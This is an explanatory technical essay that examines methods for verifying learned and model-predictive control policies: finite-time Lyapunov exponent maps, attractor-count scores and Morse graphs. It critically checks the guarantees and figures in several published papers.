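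Once a motorised vehicle's control rule is fixed, it moves like a passive drifter in a different current, the sum of the water's velocity and its own. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) uses this to analyse simulated vehicles in a basin with two vortices side by side, where the line between them swings back and forth. The current reaches a speed of about 0.31 and the vehicle can add at most 0.1 in each direction, so it can't simply drive straight to its goal in the left vortex.

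Most of their vehicles used model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The team released two patches of vehicles close together on opposite sides of a ridge, a curve along which the separation rate is locally highest. The patches took different routes and ended with very different costs. Two other patches started far apart but inside the same ridge-bounded region, and they met. When the team increased the penalty on thrust, the ridges lengthened and became more like those of the water alone. Ridges also appeared where the planned control switches abruptly from one direction to another.

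There is a mathematical reason why ridges and costs line up. Write Φ(s) for the place where a vehicle that starts at s ends up, and J for the matrix of slopes of Φ. The squared final distance to the goal g then has the gradient

∇|Φ(s) − g|² = 2 (Φ(s) − g)ᵀ J(s).

Where J is large, a small change in the start usually changes the final distance sharply. The exception is a vehicle that has already reached the goal, because the first factor is then zero.

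Krishna and colleagues also trained one policy with deep reinforcement learning. A patch that started on one of its ridges stretched out, while the other patch held together longer. The evidence is pictures of a few patches in one simulated flow, so it supports the general idea but gives no error rate for the method.

### Computing the exponent for a trained policy

Nasir and Zenati proposed in August 2025 that engineers use these maps to verify any deterministic policy in any environment. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) is the greatest rate at which neighbouring runs separate over a fixed number of steps T, and they compute it for each starting state s in four steps:

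1. Run the closed loop for T steps. The function that takes each start to its final state is the flow map, Φ(s) = f(f(…f(s)…)), with f applied T times.
2. Find the Jacobian J(s), the matrix of slopes of Φ. Its first column shows how the final state changes when the first coordinate of the start changes slightly, and so on.
3. Compute C = JᵀJ, which fluid dynamicists call the right Cauchy–Green tensor. Multiplying J by its own transpose removes any rotation and leaves only the stretching.
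4. Take the largest eigenvalue of C. Its square root is the factor by which the most sensitive disturbance has grown, and the FTLE turns that factor into a rate per step:

σ(s) = (1/T) · ln √λmax(C)

Suppose a closed loop moves each state (x, y) to (x + 3y, y) in 10 steps. Then J has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), C has rows (1, 3) and (3, 10), and the largest eigenvalue of C is about 10.9. The stretching factor is √10.9 ≈ 3.3, so σ = ln 3.3 / 10 ≈ 0.12.

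There is no formula for the slopes of Φ when the environment is a simulator, so Nasir and Zenati estimate them from a grid of starts with spacing h. In two dimensions, with unit vectors e₁ and e₂ along the axes,

J(s) ≈ (1/h) · [Φ(s + h·e₁) − Φ(s), Φ(s + h·e₂) − Φ(s)].

One run per grid point is enough, because each point's neighbours are grid points too. Ridges of high σ are candidate repelling LCSs, which the paper describes as divides that nearby trajectories cannot cross. Its authors hypothesize that a safe policy must create strong ridges that wall off the obstacles. Finding attracting structures the same way would require running the closed loop backwards, which is generally infeasible for a learned policy, so they look for these structures by other means.

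Some of the maps are easy to interpret. In a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The map for a trained policy shows the valley walls as strongly repelling, with a spiral in the middle that matches the way the car builds up speed.

### The ridge in the one-dimensional example

In the one-dimensional example, J is a single number, the product of the rule's slopes at each step. The slope is 1.2 when the state is more than 0.625 from the goal, 0.4 when it is closer, and 0 once the state has hit the end at 4. The table gives the result for T = 30.

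| Start | Stretching over 30 steps | FTLE | State after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000001 | −0.92 | at the goal |
| 2.0 | 0.000000008 | −0.62 | at the goal, very nearly |
| 2.4 | 0.00015 | −0.29 | at the goal, very nearly |
| 2.49 | 79 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 | 237 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| 2.51 | 0 | minus infinity | crashed |
| 3.9 | 0 | minus infinity | crashed |

At 2.5 the stretching is 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237. At 3.9, right next to the crash, there is no stretching, because a run from there and its neighbours all hit the end on their first step.

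The ridge is a real barrier that no trajectory crosses, but it lies 1.5 away from the crash, and every run that starts between the two crashes. An engineer can't tell from the FTLE alone which side is safe. Its values are low on both sides, because runs that all reach the goal stay close together, and so do runs that all crash. A ridge can also appear where both sides are safe. If a robot passes a pillar on the left from some starts and on the right from others, a ridge will run up to the pillar between the two groups, even though no run hits the pillar.

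A ridge therefore separates starts that lead to different outcomes, which is useful for testing. Suppose the allowed starts are again [−2.51, 2.51], where 100 random tests have a 67% chance of finding no crash. None of the 51 starts on a grid from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1 leads to a crash. But the run from 2.4 ends at 0 while the run from 2.5 stays at 2.5, and this difference between neighboring starts shows where a tester should look more closely.

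The height of the ridge is less reliable than its position. On a grid with h = 0.1, the largest estimated stretching is (2.5 − 0)/0.1 = 25, about a tenth of the true 237. Two final states are never more than 8 apart in this example, so no estimate on that grid could exceed 8/0.1 = 80. The estimated exponent also depends on the horizon. For the same policy and boundary, it is ln 25 / 30 ≈ 0.11 over 30 steps and ln 25 / 60 ≈ 0.05 over 60.

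### When a ridge is a true barrier

Fluid dynamicists have argued about FTLE ridges for two decades. In *Definition and properties of Lagrangian coherent structures from finite-time Lyapunov exponents* (2005), Shawn Shadden, François Lekien and Jerrold Marsden defined an LCS as an FTLE ridge. They acknowledged that a ridge need not move exactly with the fluid, but estimated that very little fluid crosses it if the ridge is well defined and the integration time is long enough. In their examples, which included radar measurements of currents off Florida, the flow across the ridges was negligible.

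Haller describes a steady flow in which this estimate fails. The fluid moves to the right at speed 1 + tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 and approaches 2 far away on either side. When two nearby particles pass x = 0, the one in front speeds up first and pulls away from the other, so the FTLE has a ridge there whatever the starting time. The 2005 formula predicts zero flow across this ridge to leading order, but all the fluid crosses it at speed 1. The true repelling curve starts at the ridge and travels to the right with the fluid. Because the flow doesn't change over time, the counterexample applies to the kind of autonomous system that a fixed policy creates.

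The strict mathematical definition of a ridge was also a problem. The 2005 theory relied on conditions on the field's second derivatives. *Second derivative ridges are straight lines* shows that ridges defined this way must be straight, but most ridges in real flows curve.

Stretching also needn't mean repulsion, because the FTLE does not measure the direction in which neighbours separate. In the sideways-sliding example, take the line y = 0 and a neighbour directly above it at height 1. The neighbour ends at (3, 1). It has moved far along the line, but its height is still 1, so the line has not repelled it. If only a narrow strip of the state space slides like this, the map will have a ridge along the strip that repels nothing. *Attracting Lagrangian Coherent Structures on Riemannian manifolds* analyses a flow in which a ridge of the forward-time FTLE even attracts its neighbours.

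Haller therefore defined the structures differently in *A variational theory of hyperbolic Lagrangian Coherent Structures* (2011). His definition uses an arrow of length 1 that starts at right angles to a candidate curve and moves with the flow. The curve repels if the arrow's tip ends up at a distance greater than 1 from the curve, again measured at right angles. A repelling LCS is a curve that repels more strongly than every nearby curve. For the line y = 0 above, the distance is exactly 1, so the line does not repel even though the stretching factor is 3.3.

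Checks of this kind can remove false ridges, but they cannot recover a barrier that never produced a ridge. For such barriers, *Do Finite-Size Lyapunov Exponents Detect Coherent Structures?* (2013) recommends methods that don't start from ridges. In *A Critical Comparison of Lagrangian Methods for Coherent Structure Detection*, Hadjighasem, Farazmand and colleagues (2017) ran twelve methods on three flows, including winds on Jupiter, and followed the particles to see whether the predicted structures held together. The methods often gave different results, and even some with a solid mathematical basis produced both false alarms and misses.

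FTLE maps remain popular because they are simple and often right. *Refining and classifying finite-time Lyapunov exponent ridges* (2015) sorts ridges by whether repulsion, sliding or stretching along the ridge caused them. *Planar Lagrangian transport and scalar-gradient organization in a turbulent reacting shear layer* (2026) starts with FTLE ridges but computes the LCS curves separately. Nasir and Zenati read barriers directly from the FTLE field, so their ridges are hypothesized barriers that still need testing.

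A further difficulty is that an agent simulated in discrete steps can jump over a curve, whereas water has to pass through it to reach the other side. In the previous section's chaotic example, the policy that pushes strongly makes the agent jump from one side of the goal to the other, often without landing on it.

### A score for the walls around obstacles

To compare policies, Nasir and Zenati condense the map into a single number, Mean Boundary Repulsion (MBR), which is the average FTLE over all safe grid cells that share a side with an unsafe cell. They interpret a high MBR as strong avoidance and a low MBR as vulnerability to disturbances near obstacles.

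They tested MBR on an agent with a three-layer network that learned to cross three small grid worlds. One has a single wall, one has scattered blocks, and one has a U-shaped trap that catches agents heading straight for the goal. The table shows MBR as training progressed.

| World | Untrained | 150 episodes | 750 episodes | 1,200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0.0040 | 0.0901 | 0.1058 | 0.0994 |
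| Scattered blocks | 0.0845 | 0.0900 | 0.1100 | 0.0807 |
| U-shaped trap | 0.0101 | 0.0955 | 0.0911 | 0.0911 |

In the worlds with the wall and the trap, MBR rises sharply early in training and then levels off. In the wall world it reached 0.1029 after 50 episodes, which is higher than its final value. In the world with scattered blocks, the untrained agent scores 0.0845 and the fully trained agent 0.0807, so by this measure training made the agent slightly less safe. Nasir and Zenati call the trained values healthy and do not discuss the untrained one. Their attractor scores, however, clearly separate the two agents. They report one value per stage and no spread over repeated training runs, so readers can't tell whether differences of this size are meaningful.

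The one-dimensional example suggests why MBR can fail. Under the original policy, a start at 3.9 crashes at once and its stretching is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and in that case the published algorithm leaves the FTLE at 0. If the motor is twice as strong, so that u = −clip(0.8s, −1, 1), every start between −4 and 4 reaches the goal. Over 30 steps, a small gap at 3.9 then grows for 7 steps and shrinks for 23, which gives an FTLE of −0.66. MBR therefore scores the policy that crashes higher than the one that never does. This can happen because the score rises when neighbouring trajectories separate beside an obstacle, whereas a good policy may bring them together at the goal.

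A related problem arises in the grid worlds when the horizon is long enough for every run to reach the goal and stay there. All final states are then the same, so the differences between free cells vanish and any that remain come from the walls. The published algorithm runs the policy only from free cells, but for a cell with a wall on its right or below it, the formula also uses the wall cell's final state, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. If a program used the wall cell's own position as its final state, every agent that travelled far from the wall would produce a large difference there. This convention alone would create a ridge along the wall, in exactly the cells that MBR averages over.

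### A bound on how far two runs can separate

Alongside the maps and scores, Nasir and Zenati prove a proposition that they call a formal guarantee of local stability. Let R be a convex region of starting states, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let σmax be the supremum of the FTLE over R, the smallest number that no value in R exceeds. Then for any two starts a and b in R,

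|Φ(b) − Φ(a)| ≤ e^(σmax·T) · |b − a|.

The proof is short:

1. Draw the straight line from a to b. Because R is convex, the whole line lies in R.
2. Cut the line into very small pieces. The flow map turns each piece into a new piece, and J stretches it by at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of C.
3. By the definition of the FTLE, that factor equals e^(σT) at each point, so it is at most e^(σmax·T) everywhere on the line.
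4. Joined together, the new pieces form a curve from Φ(a) to Φ(b), and its length is at most e^(σmax·T) times the length of the original line.
5. The direct distance between Φ(a) and Φ(b) is no longer than the curve.

To keep the final separation below a tolerance ε, it is therefore enough to keep the initial separation below δ = ε·e^(−σmax·T).

The proposition is correct, but its conditions matter. Step 2 requires slopes, and a policy that chooses from a short list of actions jumps from one action to another. Imagine a version of the one-dimensional example that always pushes with full force towards the goal:

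s′ = 1.2s − 0.5 if s > 0, and s′ = 1.2s + 0.5 if s < 0.

The slope is 1.2 everywhere except at 0, where it doesn't exist. If we ignore that point, the proposition gives a bound of 0.0024 on the next separation of two states at −0.001 and 0.001, but they move to 0.4988 and −0.4988, almost 1 apart. The proposition doesn't apply to the agents in the grid worlds, because they choose actions in this way and, in any case, their states are separate cells. It still holds for a network whose output has kinks but no jumps, because the largest slope on either side of a kink limits the separation.

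The second condition is that σmax be a true supremum. A program can only take the largest of the values it has computed, and the largest slope may lie between grid points. In the original one-dimensional example with h = 0.1, the largest computed stretching between 2 and 3 is 25. If that were the true maximum, two runs that start at 2.499 and 2.501 would end at most 0.05 apart, but after 30 steps they are 0.47 apart. The true maximum is 237, which allows a separation of up to 0.474.

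Even with a true supremum, the proposition bounds only the distance between two runs at the final step, so two runs that end close together satisfy it even if both crash.

### Checking the pendulum's tolerance

Nasir and Zenati apply the proposition to a trained policy that swings a pendulum upright and balances it there. Their region R is a circle of radius 1.60 around the upright position, with the angle in radians on one axis and the angular velocity on the other. The largest FTLE they computed in R is 0.7158 over 20 steps. For a final tolerance of 0.05, the permitted initial disturbance is

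δ = 0.05 · e^(−0.7158 × 20) ≈ 0.05 / 1,650,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁸.

At the tip of a one-metre pendulum, this is 30 nanometres, far less than ordinary sensors can measure. Nasir and Zenati acknowledge that the value is small, attribute it to the exponential in the bound and the size of σmax, and present it as a concrete guarantee.

Stretching by a factor of 1.65 million in 20 steps is hard to believe for this pendulum. The arithmetic from here on is an independent check that is not in the paper.

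Finite differences on an ordinary grid could not produce such a number. The standard pendulum simulator limits the angular velocity to 8 radians per second in either direction, and the angle covers one full turn, so two final states are at most √(6.28² + 16²) ≈ 17.2 apart. On a grid with spacing h in both directions, the estimated stretching can't exceed √2 × 17.2/h ≈ 24.3/h. A value of 1.65 million would require a spacing below 0.000015, and at that spacing the circle alone would contain about 37 billion points. With 200 points along each axis of the whole state space, the largest FTLE this method could produce is about 0.32, less than half the reported figure.

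This limit holds even if a program ignores the fact that angles wrap around. Angles of 3.14 and −3.14 describe almost the same position, but plain subtraction makes them 6.28 apart, and the limit already allows for that gap. *The computation of finite-time Lyapunov exponents on unstructured meshes* (Lekien and Ross, 2010) shows how to compute the FTLE correctly on cylinders and other curved spaces, which removes the false gap. A program could exceed the limit if it disturbed each starting point by much less than the grid spacing.

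In that case the physics sets a limit instead. Each simulator step lasts 0.05 seconds, so 20 steps take one second. If two nearby pendulums receive the same motor torques, gravity can widen the gap between them by a factor of at most about 98 in that time. The policy would have to produce the remaining factor of roughly 17,000 by reacting very differently to almost identical states. A network with extremely steep slopes could do this in some regions, but Nasir and Zenati describe the pendulum's FTLE field as low and flat.

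A mix-up of units would explain the figure. If the program divided by the elapsed time of one second instead of by 20 steps, then 0.7158 is a rate per second. The stretching over the whole second is e^0.7158 ≈ 2.05, which suits a flat field, and the tolerance becomes

δ = 0.05 / 2.05 ≈ 0.024,

or about 1.4 degrees. That would be a useful tolerance, some 800,000 times the published one. Only the original code could confirm this explanation. If it is right, the published tolerance errs on the side of caution, but neither number is a proof, because both depend on the largest value at computed points.

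The region is also an odd choice for a claim about stability near the upright position. The simulator's motor can hold the pendulum against gravity only up to about 24 degrees from upright, but the circle includes a pendulum at rest 92 degrees away. From there the pendulum must fall and then swing back up. Two such runs can stay close together for the whole second while both are far from the goal.

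### What a sound bound needs, and what a grid costs

To make the bound sound, one has to replace the largest computed stretching with a number that provably exceeds the stretching at every point of the region. The simplest way is to bound the stretching in a single step. If one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most L, then T steps can multiply it by at most Lᵀ. This L must hold for all states that the runs might visit, not just those in the starting region. Finding it requires a model of the environment and a proven limit on the network's slopes, which some verification software can supply.

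A proven L lets a finite number of tests prove a specification for infinitely many starts. In the one-dimensional example, L is 1.2, so the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most 1.2^30 ≈ 237 in 30 steps. Suppose the specification is that no start in [−2, 2] crashes within 30 steps. Runs from this interval never go further than 2 from the goal, so they stay at least 2 away from both crashes. Any start within 2/237 ≈ 0.0084 of a tested start must therefore also be safe for 30 steps. Each test covers an interval about 0.017 wide, so 238 evenly spaced tests cover all of [−2, 2]. Without a proven L, these tests would not rule out a crash from a start between them.

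The number of tests grows exponentially with the horizon. For 60 steps, the proof needs about 1.2⁶⁰, or roughly 56,000, tests. With more than one state variable, multiplying the worst case of each step also overestimates the total stretch, because the direction that stretches most usually changes from one step to the next. For the pendulum under fixed torques, the worst single step stretches a gap by a factor of 1.48. Multiplying twenty such factors gives about 2,460, but the true worst case over 20 steps is 98.

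Extra dimensions are an even bigger problem. The FTLE calculation takes time proportional to the number of grid points multiplied by T, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, 20 steps per run and a simulator that computes a million steps per second, the calculation takes 0.2 seconds for the pendulum, which has two variables, and 33 minutes for a pole on a cart, which has four. It would take about two and a half years for a simulated lunar lander, which has six continuous variables and two on/off signals for its legs. A walking robot with 18 variables would need 10³⁶ runs. Haller describes the computation required for finite differences as potentially prohibitive even in three dimensions.

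For the lander, Nasir and Zenati therefore varied only the horizontal and vertical position and set the speeds, the tilt and the leg signals to zero. Their map covers only starts in which the lander is upright and motionless in the air. Each run leaves this slice of the state space as soon as the lander begins to fall, and the map would not show a boundary among starts where the lander is tilted or moving fast.

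## Attractors, traps and basins of attraction

An agent can avoid every obstacle and still never reach its goal, which violates a liveness property but not a safety property. For example, a robot that heads straight for a target behind a U-shaped wall may move back and forth inside the U forever without touching the wall. In the one-dimensional example, the goal is at 0, but trajectories can also settle at 4 and −4, where the agent crashes. If the walls there were padded, every trajectory would stay the same, but an agent that settled at 4 or −4 would stay against the wall forever, unharmed.

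An attractor is a state or set of states on which nearby trajectories settle, and it is spurious if it isn't the goal. The state 2.5 maps to itself, but it is not an attractor because every trajectory that starts beside it moves away. FTLE ridges can mark the boundary between two basins of attraction, but one has to check where the runs end to identify which basin leads to the goal.

### Counting where runs end

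Nasir and Zenati do this by simulation. They run the policy from many random starts for a fixed number of steps, divide the state space into cells, and count the runs that end in each cell. Call this count h. Tall peaks in the histogram are candidate attractors, and the Aggregated Spurious Attractor Strength (ASAS) compares the peaks outside the goal with the one inside it:

1. Take the highest count in the goal region, h(goal).
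2. Find every local peak outside the goal region.
3. Keep the peaks whose count is at least α·h(goal), where α is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the counts of the remaining peaks and divide by h(goal).

An ASAS of 0 means that no significant peak lies outside the goal. Nasir and Zenati treat a value above 1 as a critical lack of robustness.

A peak can also form where runs are merely passing through when the simulation stops. The Temporally-Aware Spurious Attractor Strength (TASAS) corrects for this. For each significant peak p, the tester starts new runs at p and measures E(p), the share that reach the goal. The peak's count then enters the sum with weight 1 − E(p):

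TASAS = Σ h(p)·(1 − E(p)) / h(goal)

Here is an invented histogram of 1,000 runs. With α = 0.05, a peak needs at least 0.05 × 700 = 35 runs to count.

| Cell | Runs ending there | New run from this cell | Added for ASAS | Added for TASAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 700 | – | – | – |
| A, a slow passage | 210 | reaches the goal | 210 | 0 |
| B, a dead end | 70 | stays there | 70 | 70 |
| C, a smaller dead end | 20 | – | 0 | 0 |

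ASAS is 280/700 = 0.4 and TASAS is 70/700 = 0.1. Cell C holds 2% of the runs permanently, but neither score includes it because it falls below the threshold. A trap in which agents cycle through several cells can be even easier to miss. If 300 runs circled evenly through 30 cells, each cell would hold only 10 runs, and both scores could be zero even though 30% of the runs were stuck.

The scores also depend on where the runs start. In the one-dimensional example, if 800 runs start at evenly spaced points between −4 and 4 and last 60 steps each, about 500 end at the goal and 150 at each trap. This gives an ASAS of 300/500 = 0.6, and TASAS is also 0.6 because no run leaves a trap. With starts between −3 and 3, the same policy scores 0.2 on both measures, and with starts between −2 and 2 it scores zero on both.

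### What the scores show in the grid worlds

The table gives the scores of Nasir and Zenati's trained policies. The three grid-world agents trained for 1,200 episodes, and the other three policies came pretrained from a public library.

| Task | ASAS | TASAS |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wall | 0.4427 | 0.0544 |
| Scattered blocks | 0.8311 | 0.0550 |
| U-shaped trap | 1.2258 | 0.0727 |
| Mountain car | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
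| Pendulum | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Lunar lander | 3.9038 | 3.9038 |

The U-shaped trap best shows why the time-aware score is useful. After 750 episodes, ASAS and TASAS were both 1.9835, so no run from any significant peak reached the goal. After 1,200 episodes, ASAS was still above 1, but TASAS had dropped to 0.0727. Most of the remaining peaks were places agents pass through on their way around the wall. MBR, the average repulsion beside the walls, was 0.0911 at both stages, so it didn't reflect this improvement.

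Nasir and Zenati write that any non-zero TASAS confirms at least one genuine trap, which would include the value of 0.0727. But they don't apply this rule consistently. They treat 0.0550 in the world with scattered blocks as evidence of a minor but persistent trap, but take 0.0544 in the wall world as certifying that the policy has no persistent traps.

In these worlds both the policy and the environment are deterministic, so every new run from the same cell is identical. E(p) can therefore only be 0 or 1, and one run per peak is enough to determine it. The trapped peaks in the wall world together hold about 5 runs for every 100 in the fullest goal cell. The agent fails every time from those starts, so a specification that covers them is false.

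The zeros for the mountain car and the pendulum mean that the sampled runs left no significant peak outside the goal, but a rare trap could still exist.

### Is the lunar lander policy really unsafe?

Nasir and Zenati's histogram for the lunar lander shows a peak at the landing pad and two bright arms. They conclude that the arms lead the lander into loops and that the policy is "demonstrably unsafe". They say this would be hard to discover without their analysis.

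The evidence comes from the same two-dimensional slice of the eight-dimensional state as the FTLE map, so every run starts upright and motionless. Episodes in the standard task instead start at the top centre of the screen with a random push, so almost all the starts in the slice would never occur in an ordinary test. The policy may well fail from some of these, and whether that matters depends on which starts the specification allows.

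The equal scores are also weaker evidence than they look. A cell on the map of horizontal and vertical positions may contain landers with very different speeds and tilts. Starting a new run from a peak therefore requires values for the six numbers missing from the map. If these are set to zero, as for the original starts, the new run begins with a hovering lander instead of the one that arrived there. A landing usually takes a few hundred simulator steps, so if the runs stop earlier, landers on a normal descent will form peaks in mid-air. According to one of the paper's captions, trajectories tend to follow the two arms to a goal region, although some don't get there. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the arms lead away from the pad.

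Nasir and Zenati don't report a return or a landing rate for this policy, so readers can't tell whether it looked successful on reward alone. A few hundred ordinary episodes would show whether it did. Even if the loops are real, a lander that circles without touching anything has failed to land, which is a different fault from crashing. The histogram is a good reason to test the policy from more starting states, but it doesn't support the verdict.

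### Putting a number on the error of a sampled basin

Sampling can support a firmer claim when it has an error bound. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) uses trained networks to estimate basins for controllers of a unicycle and a quadrotor, and compares the estimates with simulations from 50,000 starting states in each of three cases. None of these states lay inside an estimated basin but outside the simulated one, although a larger sample found one such state in each case. From this the paper concludes, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the wrongly included states occupy at most 0.0017% of the tested region, apart from any error in the numerical integration.

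This is the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with one observed failure and a much stricter confidence level, and it gives a sample size of about a million. The bound is a strong result about volume, but a specification that covers every start in those basins is false because the sample contains a counterexample.

### Following whole cells instead of single runs

To prove something about every start, one has to follow whole cells of starting states. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, do this for robot controllers, including learned ones, using a branch of topology that describes the long-run behavior of a system by a finite graph. The method has four steps:

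1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. Bound the set of states that each cell can reach after a fixed time, and draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that this set touches. The bound may be too large but never too small. Such a map is an outer approximation.
3. Find the groups of cells that can all reach one another along arrows, and collapse each group into one node. The resulting graph has no cycles apart from arrows that lead from a node to itself.
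4. Keep the nodes in which a run might stay, namely those that contain at least one arrow. Together with the order in which runs can pass between them, these nodes form the Morse graph.

A node of the Morse graph contains an attractor if no arrow leads from it to another node. A cell belongs to the proven basin of this attractor if no path of arrows from the cell reaches any other node.

The one-dimensional example needs only seven cells if each arrow stands for seven steps. The rule never reverses the order of two states, so every state in a cell lands between the points where the cell's two ends land. The table leaves out the three negative cells, which mirror the positive ones.

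| Cell | States after 7 steps | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.0035 to 0.0035 | itself |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0035 to 0.71 | the cell from −1 to 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.71 to 4 | itself and the three other cells |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | itself |

No arrow leads out of the cell around the goal or the cell from 3 to 4, so each contains an attractor. The only arrow from the cell between 1 and 2 leads to the goal's cell. This proves that every start in [−2, 2] eventually comes within 1 of the goal and is within that distance at every later multiple of seven steps, and that every start from 3 to 4 ends in the trap. The cell from 2 to 3, which contains the true boundary at 2.5, has arrows to both attractors, so the method leaves it undecided. Smaller cells would shrink the undecided region.

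### What the Lipschitz constant buys

For a robot, the end points of a cell's corners don't usually bound where the rest of the cell's states go. Vieira and colleagues therefore use a bound L on the factor by which the distance between two runs can grow, as in the previous section, but over the time that one arrow covers. Mathematicians call a closed loop with such a bound Lipschitz continuous, and L its Lipschitz constant. Every point of a box-shaped cell lies within d/2 of some corner, where d is the cell's diameter. If the program simulates only the corners and draws a ball of radius L·d/2 around each end point, the balls contain every state reachable from the cell in that time. The result holds for unlimited time because the program can follow the arrows indefinitely.

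In the one-dimensional example, L is 1.2⁷ ≈ 3.58 for seven steps, so 80 cells of width 0.1 give a radius of 0.18. Following the arrows then proves that every start between −2.3 and 2.3 reaches the goal's node, which is now the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Starts between 2.3 and 2.7 stay undecided. With the table's seven wide cells, the radius would be at least 1.8 and every cell could reach every other, so the whole line would collapse into a single node, which is correct but useless.

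The same thing happens in practice when L is too large. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (Rivas, Kalies and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of building the arrows for two-dimensional systems. For a switch made of two genes that repress each other, a Lipschitz constant reproduced the basins of the reference calculation exactly. For an oscillator whose motion stretches much more in some places than in others, the single worst-case constant merged four nodes into one and hid an unstable point in the middle.

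An L that is too small is more dangerous. Suppose a narrow pit lies between the corners of a cell's image, so that the runs from all the corners miss it but some runs from inside the cell fall in. If the balls are too small to touch the pit, the cell gets no arrow to it, and the program wrongly adds the cell to the goal's basin. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that only an estimate of L is available in practice, and suggest simulating more points inside each cell. They are right that a fine enough grid will work, but how fine it must be depends on the true L, which is unknown. With an estimated L, nobody has shown that the theorem's condition holds, so the result is a careful estimate of the basin rather than a proof. For policies that jump between a few fixed actions, generally no such constant exists.

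### How well cell maps do on learned controllers

Vieira and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum (two state variables), a car that can't reverse (three) and an acrobot (four). They compared it with a dense simulation and with a competing method that trains a Lyapunov neural network to fit the basin.

| Controller | Share of true basin found by Morse graph | Share found by Lyapunov network | Simulation steps for Morse graph |
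|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, learned | 98.5% | 30.18% | 6.6 million |
| Car, learned | 100% | 91.47% | 520 million |
| Acrobot, learned then conventional | 98.75% | 13.79% | 2.1 billion |

In the dense simulation, the learned pendulum policy reached the goal from only 18.56% of the state space. The pendulum's motor was weak, so this result is weak evidence about Nasir and Zenati's pendulum, but a tester who knew only the average score could easily miss a basin that small. For the learned car, a coarse grid produced a ring-shaped attractor around the goal, which shrank when the cells were made finer. A car that arrives pointing the wrong way drives a loop to correct its heading, and a long loop couldn't be distinguished from an endless one on the coarse grid.

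The method failed on the car with a conventional linear controller. About a million cells were too few, and one node covered 74% of the state space, so the program identified none of the basin. The competing methods did give answers for this controller, but those answers included starting states from which the car fails, which is worse than an uninformative answer if someone is going to rely on the result.

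### Large robots and learned maps

Like FTLE maps, cell maps take too much computation in many dimensions, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with dimension. Even for the acrobot's four variables, a million cells give only about 32 divisions per axis.

*MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by compressing the state first. It trains three networks on recorded trajectories. An encoder turns the robot's state into two numbers, a decoder turns these back into a state, and a third network predicts how the two numbers change. The method then builds the Morse graph in this two-dimensional latent space, where a grid takes little computation.

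The table gives the results for unseen starts. Precision is the share of starts labelled successful that do succeed, and recall is the share of successful starts that the method finds. The F-score combines the two.

| System | State variables | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 86% | 77% | 81% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
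| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 90% | 97% | 93% |

The hand is a real robot, and deep reinforcement learning produced the controllers for both the hand and the humanoid. Both systems are far too large for a grid to cover directly, but the two scores need to be compared with a baseline. The learned controllers succeed from 80–90% of starts, so a rule that labelled every start a success would have a precision of 80–90%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 89–95%, about the same as MORALS. With three latent dimensions instead of two, MORALS put the humanoid's entire space in the goal's basin, which is the same as labelling every start a success, and had a precision of 89% and an F-score of 94%. The two-dimensional map was only two percentage points more precise.

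The results for the pendulum and the cart are more impressive, because only 15–35% of starts succeed there. The result for a slower version of the humanoid is also informative, because precision was 78% with a controller that works from 50–65% of the state space. On a harder task for the hand, lifting the cube, MORALS had 100% recall and 65% precision, but labelling every start a success could have matched that.

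MORALS loses the guarantee because its theorems apply to the learned two-dimensional dynamics, and two robot states with different futures can have the same encoding. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated basin is not conservative. They also restarted training whenever it produced fewer than two attractors, which assumes that both success and failure exist. Quadrupling L for the humanoid cut recall from 91% to 48% but improved precision only from 91% to 92%, so most of the mistakes probably come from the learned networks, not the size of the cells.

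A successor, *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), works from camera images. It encodes short sequences of black-and-white silhouettes, so the network can infer speed as well as position. With three latent dimensions, precision on five simulated tasks was 97–100% and recall was 47–73%. With two, the F-score for one of the cart controllers was only 0.29. Noise in the images reduced the F-score for the humanoid, with three latent dimensions, from 0.84 to 0.30.

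Aladin and colleagues say their basins formally guarantee the long-term outcome, which is wrong even for the learned dynamics. They place a cell in an attractor's basin if some path of arrows leads from the cell to the attractor. A cell with paths to both success and failure, like the cell from 2 to 3 in the one-dimensional example, would then belong to both basins. The theorem in *Morse Graphs* requires that no path from the cell lead anywhere else.

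Rivas and colleagues show how a result about a learned model could be carried over to the real system. If the model's prediction over one arrow is never wrong by more than δ, enlarging each cell's predicted set by δ gives arrows valid for the real system too. This again needs a proven bound, not just the largest error on test data. Their experiments cover only systems with two variables.

### Choosing between runs and cells

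| Method | What a favourable result establishes | How cost grows | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of end states | the sampled runs left no large peak outside the goal | with the number of runs | 8 variables, of which 2 varied at the start |
| Cell map with a proven L | every start in the basin reaches the goal's node | exponentially with state variables | 1 variable, in the hand calculation above |
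| Cell map with an estimated L | the same, if the estimate is high enough | exponentially with state variables | 4 variables |
| Cell map in a learned space | most starts in the estimated basin succeed | exponentially with latent variables, plus training | 96 variables |

Sampling scales best to many dimensions. A thousand random runs estimate the share of starts that reach the goal to within about three percentage points, whether the state has two variables or two hundred. The histogram scales less well because the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Projecting the end states onto two axes avoids this growth but can merge different attractors into one peak.

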